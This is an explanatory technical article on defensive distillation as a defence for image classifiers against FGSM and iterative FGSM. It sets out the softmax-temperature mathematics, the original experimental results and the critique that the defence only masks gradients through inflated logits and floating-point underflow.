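# Defensive distillation against FGSM and iterative FGSM: what it does in training and what is left at inference

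## FGSM, iterative FGSM and the distillation procedure

Defensive distillation is a way of training a neural network that classifies images or other inputs, meant to stop an attacker from changing the network's answer by making small, calculated changes to the input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and argued that it makes a network less sensitive to its input, with hardly any loss of accuracy and no loss of speed. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also defeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quick attack whose success rate on images of handwritten digits fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial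 Examples* that a distilled network is as easy to fool as any other, and that existing attacks fail on it only because training has inflated certain numbers inside the network, which disrupts the attacker's calculations. Both sides accept that the attacks fail as first written, but they dispute whether distillation changes how the network responds to images or only what an attacker can compute from it.

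### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier takes an input $x$, here a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of $N$ classes. The layers of the network first compute one score per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_N(x)$. A final function, the softmax, then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

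The number $T$ is the temperature. Ordinary networks keep it at 1, and the class with the largest probability is the network's answer. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without reordering them, so the answer stays the same while the confidence drops. Take three classes, A, B and C, with their logits fixed at 10, 5 and 0:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Loss if A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
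| 1 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 | 0.869 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 1.049 |

At $T = 100$ the network still assigns A the highest probability, but only by a small margin. Papernot and colleagues found the same flattening in a ten-class network, where the average top probability was 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$, close to 0.1, the minimum possible with ten classes.

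The last column of the table is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the probabilities are from a label $Y$:

$$J(\theta, x, Y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i \log F_i(x)$$

$\theta$ is the network's parameters. An ordinary "hard" label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over the training data.

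The table keeps the logits fixed as the temperature changes, but training can change them. A network training at $T = 100$ can avoid the nearly uniform probabilities in the bottom row by producing logits a hundred times as large, since logits of 1,000, 500 and 0 at $T = 100$ give exactly the same probabilities as 10, 5 and 0 at $T = 1$. The critics' argument depends on what happens to these larger logits when the temperature is lowered again.

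### Two attacks on a finished network

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that lies very close to a correctly classified input $x$ but receives a different class. For FGSM and its iterative form, the distance between the two is the largest change to any single component of the input. The attacker can change every pixel by up to a perturbation limit $\epsilon$. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), against which Papernot and colleagues first tested their defence, instead changes a few pixels by a large amount.

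Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from the behaviour of a linear model. Such a model's score is $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and a perturbation $\eta$ adds $w^\top \eta$ to it. If each component of $\eta$ can be at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the score increases most when every component equals $\epsilon$ times the sign of its weight. The increase is then $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a digit image of 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the increase is $196m$.

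Their hypothesis was that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. A deep network has no single weight vector $w$, so FGSM puts the input gradient in its place, that is, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is provably the worst perturbation within the limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, though often a good enough one. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

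In FGSM, the attacker runs the image forward through the network to compute the loss, runs one backward pass to compute the input gradient, and keeps only the sign of each component. A defence that made every component a million times smaller without changing its sign would therefore have no effect on FGSM, unless the computer rounded the smaller values to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged when its gradient is exactly zero.

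A single straight step can overshoot or miss, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the step into many small ones. Their iterative FGSM starts from $x'_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\Big\}$$

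where $\alpha$ is the size of one small step. The clipping function acts on each pixel separately and pulls it back if it has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or has left the range of valid pixel values. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, with $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and chose the number of steps as the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which comes to 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. They called this the basic iterative method; other papers have "iterative gradient sign" or I-FGSM.

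Iterative FGSM uses the same loss gradient as FGSM but recomputes it at every intermediate image, so it can adjust as the slope of the loss changes. It also depends more heavily on the gradient, since it needs a usable one at each step. Neither attack is guaranteed to succeed, so the attacker has to run the resulting image through the network to find out whether it works.

FGSM and iterative FGSM attack a finished model at inference. They use gradients, as training does, but training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters and changes them to reduce the loss, while the attacks differentiate it with respect to the input and change the input to increase the loss. The parameters stay fixed, so Kurakin and colleagues omit them from their notation. In the terminology of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), these are evasion attacks, which belong to the deployment stage, as opposed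 to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker interferes with training.

### The four steps of defensive distillation

The defence does its work before any such attack can begin. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set the procedure out in four steps, which match the original description:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
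2. Run the teacher over the training data, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities it produces. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, the distilled network, on the same inputs with the soft labels as targets, again at temperature $T$.
4. Deploy the distilled network with the temperature set to 1.

A soft label carries more than the name of a class. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The hard label would have treated the image as a perfect 7. In the third step the cross-entropy loss has the teacher's probabilities $F_i(x)$ where the hard label used to stand:

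$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(x) \log F^d_i(x)$$

with $F^d$ for the distilled network. Every class now contributes to the sum, whereas a hard label leaves only the term for the correct one. Papernot and colleagues expected this to keep the network from fitting individual training images too tightly.

The fourth step changes only the divisor in the softmax, from $T$ to 1. The weights stay the same, and so do the logits for any given image, so the network predicts the same classes as before, but with much higher confidence. The teacher isn't needed in deployment and can be discarded.

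Papernot and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 100. At $T = 20$, their distilled digit classifier reached 99.05% accuracy on test images, against 99.51% for the same architecture without distillation, while the accuracy of a classifier for small colour photographs rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. Distillation requires a second training run, but at inference the distilled network has the same size and speed as an undefended one. The method needs a softmax or something like it, since a model without one has no temperature to raise.

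In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the idea of training one network on another's softened probabilities. They used it for compression, with a large network or a group of networks supplying soft labels for a smaller one that needs less computation to run. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size, so it does not reduce computation at inference. Its only aim is resistance to adversarial examples.

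### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and so can compute its input gradient. FGSM and iterative FGSM, as formulated, are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs for submitted inputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or only a class name.

Black-box attackers can still use FGSM in a transfer attack. They train or obtain a substitute model, compute adversarial examples using its gradient, and submit them to the target model. This works because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples, even when their architectures or training data differ. Transfer can be partial. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second maxout network on FGSM examples to make it more robust, examples computed on the original network still fooled the adversarially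 trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

From the start, Papernot and colleagues' threat model included attackers who can read the trained network or can query it and build an approximate copy. Transfer attacks matter to the dispute because they don't use the defended network's gradient. If distillation only spoils that gradient, which critics came to call gradient masking, FGSM should fail against the distilled network when computed on that network and succeed when computed on an ordinary one. A network that has really become less sensitive to its input should resist both attacks better.

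Success rates need as much care as threat models. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the particular wrong answer $t$ that the attacker chose, and the targeted form of FGSM accordingly steps downhill on the loss for $t$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

FGSM can succeed far less often than iterative FGSM when the attack is targeted. On Inception v3, an undefended network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner recorded a 100% success rate for untargeted FGSM, 2% when they chose the target class at random, and 0% when the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Iterative FGSM scored 100%, 99% and 98% on the same three tests. A claim that a defence "stops FGSM" can therefore mean little if the attack was targeted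 and rarely worked on the undefended network.

The limit on how much an attack may change an image also varies. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked and counted a success whatever its size. Papernot and McDaniel fixed $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and made one adversarial example from each of 10,000 test images. In the earlier JSMA tests, successes were counted out of 900 attempts, with nine target classes for each of 100 images, and an attempt failed if it needed more than 112 altered pixels or colour values. The classifier's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the count. If it is right on 80% of clean images, the other 20% count as successes for an untargeted attack even without any change, unless the experimenter leaves those images out.

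Nearly all of the early evidence comes from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each with 784 pixels. The digits are easy to classify, and they can stay readable under large perturbations. Almost all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read a digit after every pixel has moved by a quarter of the full range. MNIST is still used to test this defence. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025), for example, runs its attack experiments on an MNIST classifier with defensive distillation. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values in all.

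The same $\epsilon$ can represent different perturbation sizes in different papers because they scale pixels differently. Carlini and Wagner report distances for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 test images of Papernot and colleagues run from −2.22 to 2.62 after preprocessing. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is a tenth of the first range and about a fiftieth of the second.

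## The case that distillation makes a network less sensitive

Gradient attacks work because small changes to an image can change a network's output a lot. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a defence should make the network less sensitive around natural images, so that an attacker has to alter an image more to change its class. They also wanted to preserve the finished network's architecture, accuracy and speed, and they thought older remedies were inadequate. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, reduces accuracy. Penalising the input gradient directly makes training harder and limits sensitivity only very close to the training images.

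At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016, Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why distillation should make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. With soft labels, every class contributes to the training loss, and a high temperature shrinks the derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

### Soft labels and overconfidence

The probabilities that a network assigns to wrong answers carry information. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that a network gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another 2 for which these figures are reversed. The figures show which 2 resembles a 3 and which resembles a 7, but they are too small to have much effect on the cross-entropy loss. A higher temperature increases them. With the logits fixed, at $T = 20$ the first image's probability of being a 3 is about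 0.50 times its probability of being a 2, and its probability of being a 7 is about 0.35 times. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that when several classes have high probabilities, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Adversarial examples lie just across such boundaries, and a hard label contains no information about where the boundaries are.

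Take the badly written 7 to which the teacher assigns 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". During training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the label's. Training pushes on each logit until the two agree. A hard label has $p = 1$ for "7", which $q$ can never quite reach with finite logits, so training goes on raising the score for "7" and lowering the others, however much the digit looks like a 1. With the soft label, the push stops once the logit for "7" exceeds the logit for "1" by $T \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about $0.41T$. Papernot and colleagues argue that hard labels force overconfident predictions on images that mix the features of two classes, such as an 8 with some of the strokes of a 3. A network that escapes this pressure should, they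 thought, behave more sensibly on images outside its training set.

There is good evidence that soft labels can improve performance on ordinary images. Hinton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier that made 146 errors on the MNIST test set. When the same network was also trained to match a larger network's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. Another distilled network never saw a 3 during training but still recognised 98.6% of the test 3s after the researchers corrected its bias for that class.

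But in those experiments, the teacher was larger and better regularised than the network that learned from it. Defensive distillation uses the same architecture and the same images for both networks, so the teacher has no such advantage. Papernot and colleagues also point out that the loss in the second training run is lowest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would make it no more robust than the teacher. They answer that real training only approximates the optimum, from a finite number of images, and that in practice the distilled network resisted attack better. This does not explain why an imperfect copy should be more robust than the teacher rather than less.

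### Where the factor 1/T comes from

The argument about temperature is more mathematical. A network's sensitivity to its input is its Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$ with one entry for each class $i$ and each pixel $j$. An MNIST classifier has 7,840 of them. To find one entry, write the softmax as $F_i = e^{z_i/T}/g$, with $g = \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$. By the chain rule, the numerator has the derivative

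$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} e^{z_i/T} = \frac{1}{T}\, e^{z_i/T}\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor $1/T$ appears because the softmax divides each logit by $T$ before exponentiating it. The denominator is a sum of terms of the same kind, so its derivative has the same factor:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_l e^{z_l/T}\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}$$

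The quotient rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{g^2}\left( g\,\frac{\partial e^{z_i/T}}{\partial x_j} - e^{z_i/T}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} \right) = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{g^2} \sum_l e^{z_l/T}\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

Since $e^{z_i/T}/g$ is just $F_i$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, F_i \sum_l F_l\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

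The last derivative is the rate at which pixel $j$ raises the score of class $i$ minus the rate at which it raises the score of class $l$. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry because of both the $1/T$ in front and the division by $T$ inside the exponentials.

That is true when the temperature is high compared with the differences between the logits, but not in general, since the probabilities $F_i$ and $F_l$ also depend on $T$. Take three classes with logits 10, 5 and 0, and a pixel that raises only the logit of class B, at a rate of 1. The formula gives the rate at which the probability of class A falls:

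| Temperature | Fall in A's probability per unit of pixel change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | 0.0326 |
| 20 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 0.0012 |

At $T = 1$, class A has almost all the probability and B has almost none, so their product is small and A's probability barely changes. Raising the temperature to 5 makes the network's output about five times more sensitive. The factor $1/T$ outweighs the larger product only at much higher temperatures, where all the probabilities are close to $1/N$.

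The assumption of fixed logits matters more. If training at temperature $T$ produces logits $T$ times as large as an ordinary network's, their derivatives are also $T$ times as large, which exactly cancels the factor $1/T$. The derivation shows how raising the temperature affects a given network, but not what kind of network results from training at that temperature.

### From training to inference

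The distilled network runs at $T = 1$, where the factor $1/T$ is 1 and so no longer reduces sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues argue that the reduction from training persists anyway. Lowering the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, so in their account the lower sensitivity imposed by the high temperature is, "in a way", "encoded in the weights".

Soft labels change gradually as images go from a clean 7 to a 7 that resembles a 1, whereas hard labels stay at 7 and then switch to 1. A network trained on soft labels might therefore learn a function that also changes gradually between the training images. The weights would still encode that function at deployment, whatever the temperature.

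Temperature does not change the order of the classes, so for a fixed set of weights, an image that fools the network at $T = 1$ also fools it at $T = 100$. Any real gain in robustness must therefore come from different weights, but the Jacobian derivation takes the logits those weights produce as given. Papernot and colleagues presented their theoretical work as an initial step. They called the explanation an intuition that matched their experiments, and said that it needed further formal analysis, which they planned to do later. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, listed the method both as a defence in its own right and as a possible example of gradient masking.

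### The stability argument

Papernot and colleagues also drew on learning theory to argue that a distilled network should generalise well. They relied on a theorem from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, which concerns learning rules. A learning rule $A$ takes a training set $S$ of $m$ examples and returns a trained model $A(S)$. The theorem requires two properties:

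- The model's average loss on the training set comes within some margin $r(m)$ of the lowest loss possible, and the margin shrinks to zero as the training set grows.
- The rule is stable. If someone replaces one training example with another, the model's loss on any given example changes by at most $s(m)$, averaged over the choice of example to replace, and $s(m)$ also shrinks to zero.

A rule with both properties produces models whose expected loss $R$ on new examples approaches the best achievable value $R^*$:

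$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))\big] - R^* \le s(m) + r(m)$$

Papernot and colleagues apply this to distillation by considering two teachers whose training sets differ in one image. They reason that, at a suitable temperature, the teachers produce nearly the same soft labels. The distilled networks then learn from nearly the same targets, so the procedure is stable. Training also minimises the loss, which is the other property needed for generalisation, so the distilled network should generalise.

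But stability in this sense concerns replacing one of the 60,000 digits in the training set with another, not changing the pixels of a test image. Generalising here means having a low average loss on new images from the same source as the training images, whereas an attacker's images need not resemble anything from that source, as Papernot and colleagues note. Their undefended MNIST network generalised very well by this standard, with 99.51% accuracy on test images, yet JSMA fooled it in 95.89% of attempts.

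The stability argument also has technical gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the loss has an upper bound, but cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Raising the temperature can easily make two teachers agree, whatever they have learned, because with fixed logits all soft labels approach $1/N$ for every class. Papernot and colleagues concede that they did not strictly prove that distillation improves generalisation, and they knew of no good learnability results for deep networks. The optimisation problems in deep learning are non-convex, so training may not find the best solution. The argument is best taken as a reason to expect decent accuracy on clean images.

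### The JSMA experiments

The experiments are much more impressive than the theory. Papernot and colleagues built two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax. They trained each for 50 passes through the data, with and without distillation, and then attacked the networks at $T = 1$.

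The distillation tests used JSMA. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had shown that this attack reached the chosen target class 97.10% of the time against an undefended digit classifier, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. JSMA computes the Jacobian, ranks the pixels by how much changing them would favour the target class, sets the highest-ranked ones to a fixed high value, and repeats until the network classifies the image as the target class or the attack reaches its limit. The distillation tests allowed at most 112 altered features (pixels on MNIST, colour values on CIFAR-10), which is 14.3% of an MNIST image but only 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image.

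Papernot and colleagues made their 900 attempts on each dataset afresh at every training temperature:

| Training temperature | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 | JSMA success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
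| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At $T = 100$, the attack succeeded in 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different success rates for CIFAR-10, 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at $T = 20$, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. Across all temperatures, distillation lowered accuracy by less than 1.28% on MNIST and by at most 1.37% on CIFAR-10.

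The row for $T = 1$ shows distillation without a raised temperature. The attack succeeded slightly less often than it did against the undistilled network on MNIST, and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. So a second round of training on the teacher's probabilities gives little protection by itself, and the effect depends on the temperature. This doesn't refute the soft-label argument, because a teacher at $T = 1$ produces nearly hard labels.

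Papernot and colleagues also tried to isolate the contribution of the soft labels by training the MNIST network on labels with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class. These labels were softer than usual but had no information about which classes resemble each other. JSMA succeeded 86.00% of the time against this network and less than 1% of the time against the distilled one. They attribute the difference to the missing information about similarity. However, they do not mention raising the temperature for this network. If they did not raise it, the comparison changed two things at once, and the temperature could explain the result just as well.

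How much one can infer from the success rates also depends on which output the attack differentiated. Carlini and Wagner report that Papernot et al. told them JSMA used the softmax output when attacking distilled networks, instead of the logits used in the original attack. The derivatives of the softmax output can shrink without any change in the network's answers.

### Gradient sizes, robustness and confidence

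To test whether distillation reduces sensitivity, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the derivatives an attacker would use, for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation and for 172 with distillation at $T = 100$. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with it. They describe this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$ and take it as evidence that the network has learned a smoother function.

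The proposed theory cannot explain a reduction this large. At $T = 100$, the factor $1/T$ accounts for a hundredfold decrease, and only during training, because the deployed network runs at $T = 1$. Critics attribute the remaining 28 orders of magnitude to a saturated softmax rather than to a smoother function.

Papernot and colleagues also defined robustness directly, as the average size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the network's answer:

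$$\rho(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta}\big\{\|\delta\| : \text{class}(x + \delta) \neq \text{class}(x)\big\}\Big]$$

This is the right quantity to measure because it depends only on the network's answers, not on its gradients. Nobody can search every possible perturbation, so Papernot and colleagues estimated it by counting the features that JSMA altered, over all 10,000 test images and nine target classes. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the features without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$, or from about 12 pixels to 108. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$. They add that people begin to misread digits at perturbations larger than 13.79%, so a defence that forces an attacker to alter that many features achieves most of what could be expected of it.

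However, the estimate depends on the strength of the attack. JSMA can show that altering a certain number of pixels is enough to fool the network, but when it fails, a better attack might still succeed with fewer. If the 112-pixel limit from the other tests also applied here, the MNIST average could not have exceeded 14.29%, and 13.79% is what one would expect if the attack nearly always reached that limit. The metric would then only reflect JSMA's failure and would not be independent evidence that the decision boundaries have moved.

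A last measurement is hard to reconcile with the argument about overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting zero for each wrong answer. The average rose steadily from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$, which they saw as an advantage. Since the network's accuracy at $T = 20$ was 81.39%, its average confidence when it was right was about 99.6%. The badly written 7 shows how this can happen. A distilled network that matches the teacher's 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 20$ has a logit gap of about 8, which gives a probability of 0.9997 for "7" at $T = 1$. The uncertainty in the soft label used for training is almost absent from the network's output at inference.

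### The limits they admitted

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had left much untested. They had measured distance only by the number of altered features, and suggested that others try different measures. They had not compared distillation with ordinary regularisation because earlier work had found regularisation inadequate against adversarial examples. They also acknowledged that the defence might fail against FGSM, genetic algorithms, or L-BFGS, an optimisation method that searches for a small adversarial perturbation. Early results on label smoothing made them hopeful about defending against these attacks.

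They were less cautious about attackers who adapt. They wrote that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already designed to be approximately optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing that a network was distilled.

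## The case that distillation only hides the gradient

Two months after Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner argued that an attacker who knows how it works can exploit the network's oversized logits. In their account, training at a high temperature inflates the logits, and running the network at $T = 1$ feeds them to an ordinary softmax. The logits are far too large for this softmax, so numerical rounding makes the input gradient useless, but the same adversarial examples remain.

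Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, accordingly list defensive distillation under gradient masking. They write that the main weakness of all these defences is that the defences confuse attackers without removing the adversarial examples. They also define gradient masking as deliberate concealment, which doesn't fit the aim of Papernot and colleagues, who set out to make the network smoother.

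### How training inflates the logits

Cross-entropy training on hard labels pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. At temperature $T$, the teacher needs logits $T$ times as large as an ordinary network's to get equally close. The distilled network has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature, so it learns large logits too.

Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the $L_1$ norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. Its mean was 5.8 for an undistilled network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 for a network distilled at $T = 100$ (standard deviation 457). This 83-fold increase is a little short of the predicted hundredfold. The large standard deviation means that some images produce much smaller logits than others, so a usable gradient probably survives for some of them.

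Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that the logits grew by less than a factor of $T$. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, and distillation at $T = 30$ made its logits roughly 15 times larger. "$T$ times larger" is therefore a rule of thumb. But because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, a factor of 15 is enough to saturate it on many images.

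### The input gradient of the loss

FGSM differentiates the cross-entropy loss. As before, let $q_i$ be the network's probability for class $i$ and $p_i$ the label's. The logarithm of the softmax is

$$\log q_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

and since the label's entries sum to 1, the loss becomes

$$J = \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i z_i$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to the input gives $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i \nabla_x z_i$, so

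$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T} \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, \nabla_x z_i$$

So the gradient depends on the factor $1/T$, the errors $q_i - p_i$, and how strongly each pixel affects each logit. The table shows how these change in a distilled network from training to inference, assuming its logits are exactly 100 times those of an ordinary network.

| Network | $1/T$ | Errors $q_i - p_i$ | Logit gradients $\nabla_x z_i$ |
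|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $T = 1$ | 1 | ordinary | ordinary |
| Distilled, in training at $T = 100$ | 1/100 | ordinary | 100 times larger |
| Distilled, at inference with $T = 1$ | 1 | almost zero | 100 times larger |

In training, the input gradient is the same as an ordinary network's. At inference, the factor of $1/T$ is gone but the larger logit gradients remain, so a small input gradient must be due to smaller errors.

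For a hard label $y$, the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - q_y$, which allows a more telling form:

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq y} q_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each wrong class $i$ contributes to the loss gradient the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by its probability $q_i$. An untargeted attacker wants this direction, but when the softmax saturates, all the weights $q_i$ are tiny.

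### Three regimes in 32-bit arithmetic

For an image of class A, an ordinary network might have logits 5, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C. If the logits grow in proportion to the temperature, a network distilled at $T = 20$ has logits 100, 20 and 0, and one distilled at $T = 100$ has 500, 100 and 0. All three networks run at $T = 1$. Neural networks usually compute in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits.

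| Logits | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | −0.0244 | 0.0179 | 0.0066 |
| 100, 20, 0 (exact) | $-1.8 \times 10^{-35}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 100, 20, 0 (32-bit) | 0 | $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$ | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, or 0 |
| 500, 100, 0 (exact) | $-1.9 \times 10^{-174}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-218}$ |
| 500, 100, 0 (32-bit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

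With logits of 5, 1 and 0, the gradient is perfectly usable.

Multiplying the logits by 20 distorts the gradient. The 32-bit format can store $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$ but not 1 plus that number, because near 1 it cannot represent differences smaller than about $10^{-7}$. The software therefore computes A's probability as exactly 1, subtracts the label's 1 and gets 0. This removes A's term, the largest, from the sum but leaves B's term, which should balance it.

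Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe this error in the standard implementations of all the main deep learning libraries. They measure confidence by the margin

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

which is 3.7, 80 and 400 in the three cases above. The top class's term disappears once the margin exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it disappears at 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%. Their remedy is to compute the top class's error as minus the sum of the others, which keeps it accurate until the others vanish too. They were concerned with training and did not test attacks, but the same change would give FGSM the correct gradient at a margin of 80.

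At a margin of 400 it would not help, because every error has underflowed. Barron and colleagues put the onset of underflow at a margin of about 88. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) gives a cutoff of 103.28 for the gap between the largest and smallest logits. These figures differ because the 32-bit format can store numbers below about $10^{-38}$ with fewer digits, down to about $10^{-45}$, unless the hardware or software sets them to zero. At $T = 100$, Papernot and colleagues found average derivatives below $10^{-40}$ for most CIFAR-10 test images, as one would expect near the bottom of this range.

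With logits of 500, 100 and 0, switching to 64-bit arithmetic alone would give the attacker a distorted gradient instead of a zero one in standard software. A 64-bit number can be as small as about $10^{-308}$, so the error of $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$ for class B does not round to zero. The top class's term still does, because the margin of 400 is above the 36.7 at which that term is lost.

### The effect on FGSM and iterative FGSM

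Because FGSM uses only signs, even a gradient $10^{30}$ times smaller produces the same adversarial image, as long as rounding has not changed or erased any of them. To see how rounding can change them, suppose that three pixels affect the logits of the ordinary network at the following rates and leave C's logit alone:

| Pixel | Effect on A | Effect on B | Correct step | 32-bit step, logits × 20 | 32-bit step, logits × 100 |
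|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1 | down | up | none |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | up | up | none |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | up | down | none |

Without the term for A, the direction in which FGSM changes a pixel depends only on the pixel's effect on B. FGSM brightens the first pixel, which raises A three times as much as B and makes the correct answer more secure. Darkening the third pixel is wrong for the same reason. When the logits are 100 times as large, every component of the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

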